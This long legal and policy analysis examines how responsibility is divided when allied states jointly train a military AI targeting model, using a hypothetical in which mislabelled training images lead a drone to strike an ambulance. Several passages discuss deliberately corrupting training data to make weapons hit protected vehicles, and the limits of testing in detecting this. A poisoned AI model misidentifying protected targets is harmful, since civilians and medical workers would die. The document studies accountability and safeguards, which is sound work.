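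Lawyers disagree about whether an honest mistake can breach the principle of distinction. Some read the principle as objective, so that attacking civilians breaches it whatever the attacker believed. Others think that "directing" an attack at civilians implies some intent. Pacholska finds modest support for the second view. In 2005 the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission looked for evidence that the shelling of civilian property was intentional or involved other unlawful conduct. A 2017 British judgment on arms exports to Saudi Arabia described the principle as a ban on intentional attacks, and Israel, New Zealand and the United States have taken similar positions. In the ambulance case, this old disagreement may matter more than anything new about AI.

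Boutin also concludes that there is no gap in state responsibility, but takes the worry more seriously. State responsibility depends on human conduct, and an operator who has two seconds to approve a machine's suggestion is hardly deciding anything. Boutin therefore considers the earlier decisions of the officials who chose the system and the commanders who deployed it. In the example, one of these people could be the officer of A who approved the autumn version without asking how it performed on ambulances.

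Both arguments work best when one state has built and used the system. In joint training, another state's staff make some of the important choices, and A's commander may have no right to look at C's images. Pacholska leaves open whether bad information from an AI intelligence system is a mistake of fact or a technical error, and notes that lawyers have traditionally not treated harm from technical errors as a breach. If C's labels counted as a technical error in A's drone, A might benefit from not testing, because it could escape responsibility for a fault it could have found with a few hundred test images.

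### Three routes to responsibility

Boutin distinguishes three ways a state can become responsible for military AI: by using it, as when A strikes the ambulance; by developing or buying it; and by being involved in what other states or companies do.

Development matters because all three partners took part in it. Boutin argues that states must design, train and test military AI so that forces can use it lawfully, and must stop or redesign a system that cannot meet that standard. This duty comes partly from the requirement to review weapons. Under this argument, A, B and C could each have broken an obligation before the drone took off, even if it had never hit anything.

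A state that buys AI has a similar duty to question its supplier, whether a company or a public body. Boutin writes that "wilful blindness is not an excuse" and that secrecy does not remove the duty. This applies naturally to a partner that accepts another's update. A could not defend itself simply by saying that C had kept its images secret, because A could have insisted on a shared test or refused the update.

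The third route matters most for C. If a state helps an ally with targeting, it may become responsible once it learns that the ally is misusing the help. Boutin gives the example of a state that supplies suggested targets for an ally to verify. The ally attacks them without proper human approval, and the supplier learns of this, for instance because the mistakes keep recurring. This route is based on Article 16 and on the first article of the Geneva Conventions.

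### A duty of diligence

Common Article 1, the first article of each of the four Geneva Conventions of 1949, commits states "to respect and to ensure respect" for the conventions in all circumstances. Roscini (2026), in *Military AI and Common Article 1*, reads "to ensure respect" as a duty of due diligence. Under this reading, a state must take all reasonable measures to prevent violations it can foresee, but it need not guarantee that none will occur.

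For AI, Roscini argues that the duty covers a system's whole life. A state should train its personnel in the system's limits, check the quality of the data, protect the system against cyberattack, set conditions for suppliers and investigate incidents. Testing and legal review must continue for as long as the state uses the system, including after retraining. A's test of the spring version would therefore not have been enough for the autumn version.

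A duty of diligence fits a shared model better than Article 16 does, because a state can breach it without knowing about any particular strike. But the duty is also vague. A court would have to decide what was reasonable for a labelling office, and might well consider what comparable armed forces do. If hardly any of them have a second person check the labels, C could argue that it met the ordinary standard.

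It is also unclear whether the duty reaches beyond a state's own forces and the people under its jurisdiction. Roscini lists the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the UN Security Council, the International Court of Justice, several states and a growing number of scholars as supporting the wider reading. Under that reading, states must use whatever influence they have to stop others' violations, and must not supply AI systems, expertise, operational data or intelligence if they can foresee unlawful use. Others reject it. In 2016 Brian Egan, then legal adviser to the US State Department, said that the United States did not share this reading, although as a matter of policy it encourages its partners to obey the law.

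Roscini does not try to settle the dispute, and only works out what would follow if the wider reading were right. C's position depends heavily on which reading is correct. Under the wider one, C must consider whether its contribution might lead A to attack protected vehicles. Under the narrower one, C must ensure that its own forces obey the law, but is not responsible for A's targeting. It could be argued that even the narrow duty covers C's labellers, because they work on C's own territory. But the violation that C failed to prevent would still be A's, and the narrow duty does not extend to other states' violations.

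### The scholars' proposal for shared responsibility

The 2001 articles mostly treat responsibility state by state. Six international lawyers, including Boutin, have tried to address cases where several states cause one injury. *Guiding Principles on Shared Responsibility in International Law* (Nollkaemper, d'Aspremont and colleagues, 2019) sets out 15 principles with commentary, and appeared in a journal in 2020. The principles are scholars' proposals and do not bind states. Some restate existing law and others would change it, and the drafters promise to mark the changes in their commentary.

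Several states can be responsible for a single act if it is attributable to each of them, which lawyers call multiple attribution. Nollkaemper and colleagues give the example of two soldiers from different coalition partners who operate one tank and unlawfully kill a civilian. They also describe common organs, which act for several states and have no separate legal personality, such as the authority through which Britain and the United States ran occupied Iraq.

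If A, B and C set up a joint office to label images and approve new versions, it might be a common organ. Its mistakes would then be the conduct of all three, and none could blame the others for a bad label, which may be a reason not to set up such an office. The states would have one set of decisions to defend instead of three, but they would be responsible only if there was a breach. In the example, each state labels its own images and sends an update, so the conduct remains separate.

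Separate wrongful acts can also lead to shared responsibility if they cause one indivisible injury, meaning one that can't be split into parts according to who caused what. Two states might bomb the same hospital at the same moment, when either bomb would have destroyed it. Or two failures might cause harm only in combination, which is closer to the ambulance case. That harm might have been avoided if either C's labels had been right or A had tested the model properly.

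Nollkaemper and colleagues compare the second pattern with the Corfu Channel case of 1949. Someone had laid mines in Albanian waters, and Albania failed to warn the British warships that struck them. The International Court of Justice did not reduce what Albania owed on the ground that another state had laid the mines. The comparison is limited, however, because Albania's silence was itself a breach. In the scholars' scheme, a lawful act does not become wrongful by combining with someone else's wrongful one, so C's labels count only if C broke a rule in producing or sending them.

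The proposal on concerted action would go further. States act in concert when each takes part in a course of conduct to achieve agreed goals, which may be lawful. If one state then commits a wrongful act, the others share responsibility if they knew or should have known the circumstances and if their own conduct helped cause the injury. Unlike Article 16, the proposal sets no minimum for how much each participant must have helped.

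Training a shared model looks very much like concerted action, and B might fall under this principle even though its labels were correct, for instance if it knew that A was skipping its tests and kept training with A anyway. But the 2001 articles contain no such rule, and Nollkaemper and colleagues acknowledge that international judgments on the point are rare. The view that international law already forbids concerted action of this kind rests largely on scholarship, so it probably poses little legal risk to B.

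The principles would make each responsible state liable for the whole injury. The duty to compensate has an exception for a state whose part in the injury was negligible. If A and C were both responsible for a loss of 3 million euros, the injured side could claim all of it from A, and A could then ask C for a share. The principle on shares contains no formula, so C might offer 0.6 percent, because its bad labels made up that share of all labels, while A might ask for 60 percent, because they made up that share of the ambulance labels.

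The argument for joint liability is that victims should not have to prove which state caused which part of the damage, when they can seldom bring more than one of the states to court. Joint liability would also give partners a reason to agree on their shares beforehand. The International Law Commission, however, warned against carelessly importing it from national legal systems. In its 2022 judgment on what Uganda owed the Democratic Republic of the Congo, the International Court of Justice later said that one of several actors may sometimes have to pay for all the damage, and that in other situations each should pay for a part.

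### Three versions of C's mistake

C could have produced its 600 bad labels by honest mistake, through carelessness or on purpose. The law might treat these cases very differently, even though the model and the strike would be the same in each.

**An honest mistake.** Suppose that C trained its labellers and had a second person check a sample, but the ambulances were converted army trucks and mud hid their markings. C has then taken reasonable measures and knows of no error. It seems to have breached no obligation, even on the wider reading of Common Article 1.

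A's responsibility depends on its own conduct. If it flew the model without testing it on ambulances, or fired without looking at the video, it probably breached the duty to take precautions and is responsible alone. If A tested the model properly, checked the target as well as it could and still made a reasonable mistake, there may be no breach by any state, on the view for which Pacholska finds support. The people in the ambulance would then have no claim under these rules against any of the three states, although A might still choose to pay them.

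**Carelessness.** Suppose C rushed the labelling, gave it to untrained staff and had nobody check it. A may still be responsible for the strike. Its own position is weaker if it knew, for instance from a warning on the form, that nobody had checked the labels, because its mistake would then hardly be reasonable.

C was at fault in an ordinary sense, but Article 16 does not cover its conduct. C did not know that the labels were wrong, or that A would attack an ambulance or skip a check, and it did not intend to help with either. Even knowing about the labels would not have been enough, because Article 16 requires knowledge of the circumstances of A's wrongful act. C could expect A to test the model before arming a drone with it.

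The Guiding Principles would relax the test by requiring only that C "should have known" the circumstances, not that it intended to help. Nollkaemper and colleagues acknowledge that dropping intent departs from the commission's approach, but argue that intent is almost impossible to prove when governments act in secret. The injured side would still have to show that C should have foreseen an unlawful strike by A, and not just a less accurate model. A claim based on C's own lack of diligence looks more promising, if the wider reading of Common Article 1 is right.

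One reply to the knowledge test is that a state should not benefit from wilful blindness. Boutin makes this point about states that acquire AI, as state A does in the example. Harriet Moynihan, a British international lawyer, makes a similar argument about Article 16 itself, for states that deliberately avoid learning about an ally's violations despite credible evidence.

Suppose one of C's labellers writes to the project office that some of the "trucks" have red crosses on them, and the head of the office decides not to open the file. It seems fair to treat C as if it knew about the labels, but C still doesn't know of any unlawful attack. Suppose A then strikes an ambulance in June and sends its partners a report. C doesn't read it and contributes the same images to the July training round. If A strikes another ambulance in August, C has avoided learning about both the fault and what A does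 with it.

So the reply is much stronger for a second strike than for a first. It also does not cover plain carelessness, since an office that never thought of checking its labels has not avoided any evidence. The commission's requirement of intent also remains an obstacle, unless a court is willing to infer intent from C's decision to carry on.

If an official of C ordered the false labels so that A would attack ambulances, C's knowledge and intent would be easy to establish. But Article 16 applies only if A committed a wrongful act. The more convincing C's deception was, the more likely it is that A's mistake was honest and reasonable, in which case there is no wrongful act for C to have assisted.

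C would instead have to answer for its own act, because its officials used A's drone to hit a protected vehicle, much as they might have used their own weapon. If the Geneva Conventions bound C in the conflict, this would clearly be a failure to "respect" them. It would also be a wrong against A. Under the Guiding Principles, an excuse that protects A does not automatically protect C. If A also skipped its tests, both could be responsible.

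All three versions leave the same 600 labels in the data, so an investigator who had the images, the updates and every version of the model could not tell the three apart. The evidence to distinguish them would be in C's staff records, instructions and messages, which C controls and will be reluctant to hand over.

### The people involved

Individuals can face criminal charges even when a state is also responsible. Coco (2026), in *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law*, considers an official who corrupts an enemy's training data so that its weapons will strike hospitals and refugee shelters. The official could be guilty of the war crime of attacking civilians if a court accepts that corrupting data counts as an "attack". Coco would treat the official as the direct perpetrator because the AI system is only a tool. In the example, if a soldier of A approved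 the strike in good faith, a prosecutor might instead argue that the official committed the crime through an innocent person.

Most labellers face little risk of prosecution. The statute of the International Criminal Court generally requires intent and knowledge. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness for attacks on civilians, which could cover a commander who knew that the model confused ambulances with trucks and used it anyway. Coco explains that negligence is generally not enough for a war crime. Prosecutors may also struggle to single out one person because so many people contribute to an AI system. Criminal law would therefore be most useful in the deliberate version, if someone could prove intent.

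### Suing one of several states

Suppose the people in the ambulance came from a fourth state, D, and D wants to bring a case at the International Court of Justice. The court can hear the case only if the state D sues has consented to its jurisdiction, either in advance or for this dispute. The United States, for example, withdrew its general consent in the 1980s. Even if the state D sues has consented, that may not be enough if the case is mainly about the conduct of another state that has not.

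This second obstacle goes back to the Monetary Gold case of 1954. German forces had taken gold belonging to the National Bank of Albania from Rome during the war, and France, Britain and the United States later had to decide who should get it. Britain wanted it towards what Albania owed it from the Corfu Channel case. Italy claimed it because Albania had taken over the bank, in which Italy held most of the shares. The judges declined to decide Italy's claim because they would first have had to rule on whether Albania had wronged Italy, and Albania was not a party and had not consented.

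Australia, New Zealand and Britain had jointly held authority over the Pacific island of Nauru, where phosphate mining had ruined much of the land. Nauru sued only Australia, which objected that a judgment would also be a judgment on the other two. In 1992 the International Court of Justice let the case go ahead, because it could assess Australia's obligations without first deciding whether New Zealand and Britain had broken theirs. It left open whether Australia would have to pay for all of the damage or only part. Australia settled in 1993 for 107 million Australian dollars, and the other two each agreed to contribute 12 million.

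If D sues A, the case should resemble Nauru's, because the judges can examine what A checked before it fired without ruling on C. If D sues C for aiding A under Article 16, the judges must first find that A acted wrongfully, and the Monetary Gold rule would very probably prevent this unless A also took part in the case. D would do better to accuse C of breaching a duty of its own, such as the duty of diligence, but only if D can frame a claim that doesn't require a finding against A. The Monetary Gold rule therefore adds to the difficulty of the knowledge test and makes it hard to hold C responsible in court even when A is plainly at fault.

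Victims cannot bring a case before this court. They could try a human rights court or a national court, but their claim might still cover only one of the states. In 2012 the European Court of Human Rights found Macedonia responsible for handing Khaled El-Masri to American agents who then mistreated him. As Nollkaemper and colleagues note, the court ruled on Macedonia's wrongful conduct but not on that of the United States.

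### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

States could settle some of this in a new treaty. The obvious forum has been the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose members have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years. In 2019 their expert group affirmed that humans remain responsible for decisions to use such weapons and cannot transfer accountability to machines. In its 2022 report, which Pacholska quotes, the group added that a state is responsible for every wrongful act involving them. That statement confirms that the 2001 articles apply, but does not explain how to divide responsibility among states that trained a system together.

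The convention's latest review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026. According to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), it gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draw up an international instrument. The members put off deciding whether the instrument will be binding. Every decision required consensus, and the United States and Russia opposed a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) reports that on the last night of talks, "negotiate" became "elaborate" and a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions" was removed.

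Neither Jurist nor Løvold reports any agreement on accountability. The expert group could still take up the issue, and a rule on who answers for training data would be useful, but the talks concern weapons that select and attack targets without further human intervention. If a soldier of A approves each strike, A's drone may fall outside that definition. B's analysts use the same model in software that counts military trucks, and that software would fall outside it too.

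## National rules of engagement and weapons reviews in a coalition

Courts examine a strike after it has happened, but states also have two controls that apply beforehand. Rules of engagement set out when and how a state's forces may use force, and in a weapons review, its lawyers examine new equipment before it is used in combat. Both controls are national, and both work best when a state can distinguish its own equipment and decisions from its allies', which is hard with a jointly trained model.

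### How a coalition agrees its rules

Rules of engagement (ROE) may be stricter than the law but never looser. A government might forbid its pilots to attack bridges, for example, even where the law of war would allow it. Most ROE are secret, so the *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement* (Cole, Drew and colleagues, 2009) provides a public list of numbered rules that any country can use, on matters from warning shots to satellites. A planner picks the rules that a mission needs and fills in the details left blank. If no rule covers an action, commanders must assume that they may not take it, except in self-defence.

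A commander who needs more freedom has to ask for it. In the handbook's example, a naval commander requests two new rules, one allowing force against ships that interfere with the mission and one allowing entry into a neighbour's territorial sea to stop smugglers. Headquarters grants the first but refuses the second because of pending diplomacy.

A coalition has to reconcile its members' rules of engagement. Goddard (2017), in *Understanding the Challenge of Legal Interoperability in Coalition Operations*, describes two extremes. In the first, all members follow common rules, each as strict as the most cautious member wants. The commander then knows what every unit may do, but some states must hold back from attacks they consider lawful. In the second, each state follows its own rules and keeps its full freedom, but the commander has to remember who will do what.

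Most coalitions settle somewhere in between. NATO members agree on a common plan, and each may then declare caveats, which are extra limits on its own forces. Cole and colleagues advise allies to negotiate their differences and tell each other about any that remain. *A Foreign Perspective on Legal Interoperability* (Larkin and Bartels, 2020) argues that expecting all allies to interpret international law the same way is as unrealistic as expecting them all to use the same brand of rifle ammunition.

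Planners then record the differences in a matrix. The sample in the Sanremo handbook covers four invented nations that stop and search ships. Only one of them may board a ship whose crew resists, and then only if it expects little resistance. A matrix for the three states in the ambulance example might look like this:

| Action | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack a military truck | Yes | Yes | Yes |
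| Attack a tanker lorry carrying oil that the enemy sells | Yes, with permission from higher authority | No | No |
| Attack a target that only the model has identified | Yes | No | No |

A commander with this matrix will not send B's aircraft to attack an oil tanker. But a matrix can't cover everything. Goddard points out that allies may agree to target members of an armed group without settling how sure a soldier must be that someone belongs to it.

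### The red card

Many states therefore also send a red card holder, a national officer who can refuse a task on the state's behalf. *Optimizing Coalition Air Warfare* (Jacobsen and Andersen, 2019) discusses air campaigns in which a central American headquarters assigns the targets and a national team must approve each one before that nation's jet may strike it. According to a Utrecht University summary of their work, the team asks whether the state is allowed to strike the target, whether it wants to, and whether it can with the weapons available. To answer, the team needs legal advice and the pictures and other intelligence behind the target.

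The term is going out of use. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021) no longer contains it but still has a section on national approvals. The practice is also under pressure. Hart (2025), in *Redesigning NATO's Targeting Enterprise for Peer Conflict*, calls for AI-driven targeting that can handle hundreds of strikes a day, with authority delegated in advance. A national team that had to approve 300 strikes a day, working around the clock, would have less than five minutes for each. It would hardly have time to study the pictures and might end up approving whatever the model reported.

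A red card also covers only a state's own forces. When A's drone attacks, nobody consults C's red card holder, even though C's labels influenced the choice of target. C can refuse to join the next training round, but its earlier contributions stay in the parameters. The partners could give each state a veto over the release of a new model version. The public accounts of the AUKUS trials don't mention such a veto, and A would probably object to waiting for C's approval during a battle.

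### A clause for partners with different duties

Some differences between allies come from the treaties they have joined. In 2017, by Goddard's count, 21 of the United States' 27 NATO partners belonged to the same four treaties that the United States had not joined. One of these is the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions, which bans weapons that scatter many small bombs. Australia and Britain have joined it but the United States has not, so the AUKUS partners also have different treaty obligations.

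The convention also forbids its parties to help anyone do what it bans. This rule goes further than Article 16 on state responsibility because it covers help with acts that are lawful for the state being helped. Without an exception, a British officer who helped plan an air campaign might have broken the convention if an American aircraft dropped cluster bombs during it.

As an exception, Article 21 lets parties take part in military operations with states outside the convention that might use the banned weapons. A party that does so must tell those states about its obligations and do its best to discourage them from using cluster munitions. It still may not make, acquire, stockpile, transfer or use the weapons itself, or expressly ask for their use when it has exclusive control over the choice of munition.

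A training agreement could copy this structure by letting each partner train with states whose forces may do things that its own law forbids, provided the partner declares its limits and neither does those things nor asks for them. If A, a non-party, used the shared model to find a convoy and then dropped cluster bombs on it, C would have a good answer, because its images of trucks help A find trucks regardless of which weapon A then uses.

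The clause would fit less well if C labelled its images by how tightly the vehicles were parked, so that A's software could pick out convoys suitable for cluster bombs. C would not handle or choose the bombs, but its work would serve mainly to aim them. A training agreement would need an extra line forbidding contributions made for a purpose that is unlawful for the contributor. It should also specify how much indirect help is allowed, because the parties to the convention still disagree about how far Article 21 relaxes the ban on assistance.

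### Where a caveat can sit

Suppose B's caveat is that its forces may not attack oil tankers. B can put that limit in its orders, in software around the model, in a national version of the model, or in the training labels.

Orders are the simplest way for a partner to apply its own rules. B can order its crews never to attack a tanker, whatever the model reports, and can change that order the same day without affecting the other partners. Soldiers in coalitions already follow both national and coalition instructions. But a crew can obey the order only if it can tell that the target is a tanker, which it can't do if the screen shows only a red dot marked "target, 92 percent".

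A filter is a small program between the model and the screen that can hide every detection of a certain class, or show only those above a chosen confidence. In the Lieber Institute's *Diverging Standards in the Legal Review of LAWS* (2025), Davit Khachatryan describes similar software settings that would adapt Fury, an American combat drone, to different national doctrines. American policy accepts an attack that goes ahead unless a supervisor vetoes it in time, while British doctrine expects a person to confirm such an autonomous strike, so the two countries could fly the same model with only that setting changed.

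A filter is a good place for a national caveat because B's lawyers can inspect and test it without seeing anyone's images. However, a filter can use only the distinctions that the model makes. If the model gives C's ambulances a score of 0.97 as trucks and gives real trucks about the same score, any threshold that hides the ambulances will also hide most of the trucks.

B could teach the model a new distinction by fine-tuning its copy, which means training it further on B's own images. Its partners would not have tested the resulting model, and B would have to repeat the fine-tuning after every joint round. B would also have to keep its national version out of the joint training. If it sent the fine-tuned parameters back to the aggregator, they would enter the average with a weight of 0.3, and B's caveat might cause A's drones to start overlooking tankers.

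A state can unintentionally write a national caveat into the training labels. That is the worst place for one, because the labels affect every partner's training.

### How one state's definition reaches everyone

Most states accept that an object is a lawful target only if it makes an effective contribution to military action. Goddard explains that the United States reads this to include objects that sustain an enemy's war effort, so it treats some economic objects as lawful targets even though its allies consider them civilian. Suppose A takes the American view and the shared list of labels has only two entries, "target" and "civilian vehicle".

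The three states have 2,000 pictures of oil tankers among them. A's staff label their 1,200 as "target", and the staff of B and C label their 800 as "civilian vehicle". Every label is correct under the instructions that the labeller received. If the tankers all look alike, training will look for the score p, the model's confidence that a tanker is a target, that makes this average penalty as small as possible:

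```
−[ 0.6 × ln(p)  +  0.4 × ln(1 − p) ]
```

The minimum is at p = 0.6, the share of pictures that A labelled. (Federated averaging would give a similar but not identical score.) If the drones report everything above 0.5, B's drones will report oil tankers as targets, although B's government considers them civilian and told its labellers so. If A sets its threshold at 0.7, its drones will ignore vehicles that it regards as lawful targets.

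The model may also learn a distinction that matches no partner's legal view. Suppose A labels tankers as targets and the other partners label them as civilian. If A photographed its tankers in the desert and the others photographed theirs in snow, the model may learn to treat desert tankers as targets and snowy ones as civilian.

NATO's documents record such disagreements. Under its 2021 targeting doctrine, forces should presume, in case of doubt, that a normally civilian object is not contributing to military action. The United States recorded a reservation, saying that customary law contains no such presumption. Under the doctrine, a hospital that houses a command post also remains protected while it treats patients. The United States objected that military use ends the protection, and Germany objected to the doctrine's wording on dual-use objects in general. Labellers from these countries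 could therefore mark the same picture of a hospital differently even if they all followed their instructions.

National positions on the law of war also change. In 2023 the Pentagon revised its Law of War Manual to tell commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. Images labelled under the old position keep their labels until someone reviews them.

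The partners could avoid much of this by labelling only what a picture shows, such as "tanker lorry, no military markings". Each state would then keep its own table, outside the model, of what its forces may do about each kind of vehicle. The labels must be detailed enough for every partner's table, so B should check before training starts that tankers have their own label. Even then, the model could not be used to determine whether a particular tanker is a lawful target, because a picture does not show who receives the money from the oil.

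### Ethical interoperability

Allies that agree on the law may still have different principles for using AI. Military AI ethicists call this problem ethical interoperability. They argue that a state should use an ally's AI system, or act on its results, only if the system meets the state's own principles as well as the ally's.

Differences in principles could cause a failure even within one government. At the US Army's Project Convergence exercise in 2020, data from intelligence agencies' satellites reached Army artillery as targets in under twenty seconds. The Pentagon's principles require that people can switch off a system that misbehaves. The intelligence agencies' list has no such principle, although their guidance partly addresses the issue. The system could therefore have met the principles of the agencies that ran it but not those of the soldiers who fired on its results. The differences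 can be greater between countries, because Australian and French documents also stress national control over the technology.

The ally would have to disclose more than how the system performs, since the same software may be easy to switch off in one headquarters and impossible to switch off in another. It would also have to describe how its people use the system and, because some principles concern testing over a system's whole life, how they built it. No defence ministry is likely to accept disclosing that much.

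As a compromise, the ethicists propose that allies agree beforehand on a zone of systems and uses that are unlikely to violate any member's principles. A state that builds a system would itself certify that the system belongs in the zone. The zone can include lethal systems such as Aegis, which defends warships and is well understood and easy to control. Software that picks staff for promotion is less dangerous, but it may be biased and impossible to explain.

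Self-certification relies on the builder being honest. The proposal argues that allies have valuable relationships to lose, and that the builder would already have done most of the checking under its own rules. That seems reasonable when one state builds a system and another borrows it. But in joint training, C could certify its labels in good faith and still be wrong about 600 ambulances. No partner could certify the whole model from its own knowledge, because A knows its own 60,000 images but has never seen C's. A certificate for a shared model would have to rest mainly on tests of the finished version.

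### Who has to review a weapon

Weapons reviews have a firmer legal basis than rules of engagement. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires a party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. According to Khachatryan, every NATO member except Turkey and the United States has ratified the protocol.

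The United States has nevertheless reviewed its weapons since 1974 under a policy that the Pentagon treats as binding. In the 1990s the Army cancelled a laser weapon after a review found that it would cause unnecessary suffering. Many states with a treaty duty to review weapons do less. Khachatryan reports that only a minority of the protocol's parties review all new weapons systematically, and that fewer than half of NATO's members carry out formal Article 36 reviews. In the example, C might be legally bound to review the shared model but have no office with the expertise to do it.

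It is also unclear whether every use of the model counts as a "weapon, means or method of warfare". A's armed drone surely does, but B's analysts only use the model to count trucks. In *Legal Reviews of Military AI* (July 2026), Goussac and Liivoja find a broader basis for reviews in the duty of diligence under Common Article 1, which isn't limited to weapons or to the time before forces start using them. Their earlier Lieber Institute article, *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025), recommends checking whether the law regulates anything a system does. By that test, B should review its counting software if commanders choose targets from the counts.

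One ally's review of a weapon doesn't relieve another of its duty to conduct its own. Khachatryan writes that an American drone becomes "new" again when France, Poland or Norway orders it. Tobias Vestner and Nicolò Borgesano say the same of software in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (2025). The reasons are practical as well as legal. The second ally may have joined treaties that the first has not, and it may put the model on a different drone and give its crews different orders.

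B's lawyers can still start from A's test results, but they may not get much further, since export controls and trade secrets can keep them from seeing the code and learning how the system works. Joint training gives every partner this problem. All three are developing the model, so Article 36 would seem to require a review from each one that is a party to Additional Protocol I, but none of their lawyers can look at all the training images.

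Khachatryan suggests shared verification tools and mentions a possible review cell for the whole alliance. A cell could assemble one good set of ambulance pictures and run the tests once, which would help C most. Each state would still have to reach its own legal conclusion.

### When retraining calls for a new review

Article 36 requires states to review new weapons, and a shared model may change every few days. Goussac and Liivoja ask when a modification makes a system new enough to need another review, but do not set a threshold. Vestner and Borgesano borrow one from the Tallinn Manual 2.0, an expert guide to the law on cyber operations: significant changes require a new review, but minor ones that do not alter a tool's operational effects do not. Khachatryan would reopen the review for each major software build or change of payload, and warns that one update could be held for weeks in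 a European export office while lawyers trace where the new training data came from.

A full review after every retraining would be unworkable. At the AUKUS pace of one new version every ten hours, a model would be 33 versions out of date by the end of a two-week review.

Reviewing only major builds has the opposite fault, because it can miss significant changes. When A moves from the spring version to the autumn one, only the parameters change, and an engineer would call the update routine. But the autumn version was trained on C's ambulance data. The Tallinn test handles this case better, because a model that mistakes ambulances for trucks plainly has different operational effects. However, A would have to measure those effects to know that the change was significant.

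### A range of permitted change

One solution is to review a range of behaviour in advance. Lawyers who study weapons that learn in the field have proposed that a review should cover both what the system does now and what it could learn to do before the next review. A weapon that learned to hit moving vehicles more accurately would remain approved, but one that learned to fire closer to civilians than the reviewers had assumed would need a new review, even if it destroyed more targets.

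For the shared model, A's lawyers might approve any retrained version that meets these conditions:

- It mistakes fewer than one in a hundred ambulances for trucks, with similar limits for other protected vehicles.
- A uses it only with the cameras, regions and seasons that the tests covered.
- It has no new class of vehicle that A's crews may attack.
- It comes from the same partners and the same base model.

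The condition on regions and seasons matters because the same model can be safe in one region or season and unsafe in another. Khachatryan describes a flying munition that American reviewers reportedly cleared only for open battlefields until its sensors could distinguish rifles from medical stretchers.

Suppose that the autumn version mistakes 30 percent of ambulances for trucks. With 299 different ambulance pictures in the test, it would almost certainly fail. If the test had only five, the chance of it getting all of them right would be

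```
0.7^5 ≈ 0.17
```

so about one time in six the faulty version would look perfect. And if the lawyers had set a limit only for overall accuracy, it would pass every time, because ambulances are such a small share of the vehicles. The range catches C's error only if somebody thought of ambulances when writing it and found enough pictures of them. Goussac and Liivoja add that a model trained on manipulated data may misclassify targets in ways that tests under normal conditions do not reveal. Staying inside the range is therefore weak evidence against a deliberate attack.

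The partners should also compare each new version with the last one the lawyers reviewed. If the rule instead allowed the error rate to rise by half a percentage point over the previous version, twenty retrainings could add ten points without triggering a review.

With those precautions, a range looks better than either reviewing everything or waiting for a major build. But it will not keep the allies on the same version. B's lawyers may set a stricter limit than A's, so a new version could be acceptable to A but not to B. A would then fly the new version while B kept the old one, and a commander receiving reports from both would need to know which version each had used.

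### Who can say no

Samuel White, a military lawyer at UNSW Canberra, argued in July 2026 that closer integration does not change who holds legal authority. An ally's approval of an operation does not authorise Australian forces to take part, and an integrated headquarters does not relieve Australian ministers and commanders of their responsibilities. White points out that one country may collect intelligence, another analyse it and a third use it, which makes it hard to tell where one state's decision ends and the next begins.

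White's article is about constitutional authority to use force and does not discuss model training. A parliament is much less likely to debate a list of vehicle labels than whether to join a war, although the officials who write that list may determine for years what its forces' drones report as a target. Caveats, red cards and reviews would bring some of those choices back under national control, but only if someone in each state knows that the labels reflect such choices.

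White also warns that a state that depends on its allies' technology may find it hard to stay out of an operation, even when it is legally free to. The same could happen with a shared model. If B's lawyers reject the autumn version, B needs another model to fly with, such as an older version they have already reviewed or a national model. It also needs staff who can keep that model up to date without the other partners' images.

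## Past coalition cases: who answered, who paid and what was disclosed

There is no public case of a jointly trained military model harming anyone. The closest evidence comes from coalition operations in which one ally supplied the information, the order or the equipment and another ally's weapon did the damage. These cases show whether allied governments share evidence afterwards, who apologises and who pays, but not how often a shared model will fail or how a court would treat a wrong training label.

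These cases are also a skewed sample. The public knows about some of them mainly because a newspaper obtained a recording or reporters worked out whose aircraft had dropped the bombs. Allies may have settled other accidents well without publicity.

### The Patriot battery and the Tornado

On the night of 22 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, a US Army Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Royal Air Force held a board of inquiry, and the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises its findings.

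The Patriot's computer identified hostile missiles by their flight profile and other signs, including the lack of a reply to an IFF (identification friend or foe) signal. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars, were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide. The Tornado's flight matched these criteria when it began its descent. The battery's screen showed a missile coming straight at the crew, who had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed.

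The board listed eight contributory factors, on both the American and British sides. The Patriot crew had learned to react quickly and trust the system, and had trained on generic threats rather than Iraqi ones or false alarms. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and they had not loaded one set of IFF codes. On the British side, the Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit did not display, and the instructions for flying without IFF were misleading. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

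The AI Incident Database lists the case, although the Patriot applied criteria that people had written. The board could read those criteria, compare them with the missiles Iraq was known to have, and conclude that they should have been tighter. An inquiry into the ambulance strike would be much harder, because a neural network contains no written rule for "military truck" that an investigator could read.

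British and American investigators shared information openly. The RAF board had witness statements from both countries and said it could not have built such an accurate picture without the US Army's help. The inquiry still took 12 months. According to the Public Accounts Committee's *Twenty-First Report*, one reason was the difficulty of getting American technical data in a format that British systems could use. Three states that each kept training records in their own format would have the same trouble.

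Military investigators cooperated well with each other after the accident, but the public inquest received less cooperation. BBC News reports that the coroner, the official who investigates violent deaths in England, accused the American authorities of being less than forthcoming about the two airmen. Neither an RAF board nor a coroner can order anyone to pay, and the ministry's summary does not mention any payment between the two governments.

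### The cockpit video

Six days after the Tornado's loss, two American A-10 aircraft attacked a British armoured convoy in southern Iraq. The attack killed Lance Corporal Matty Hull and wounded four other soldiers, as CBS News' *Coroner Says U.S. Friendly Fire A Crime* reports. The pilot who fired had mistaken the vehicles for enemy rocket launchers. An American inquiry cleared both pilots and called the attack a tragic accident.

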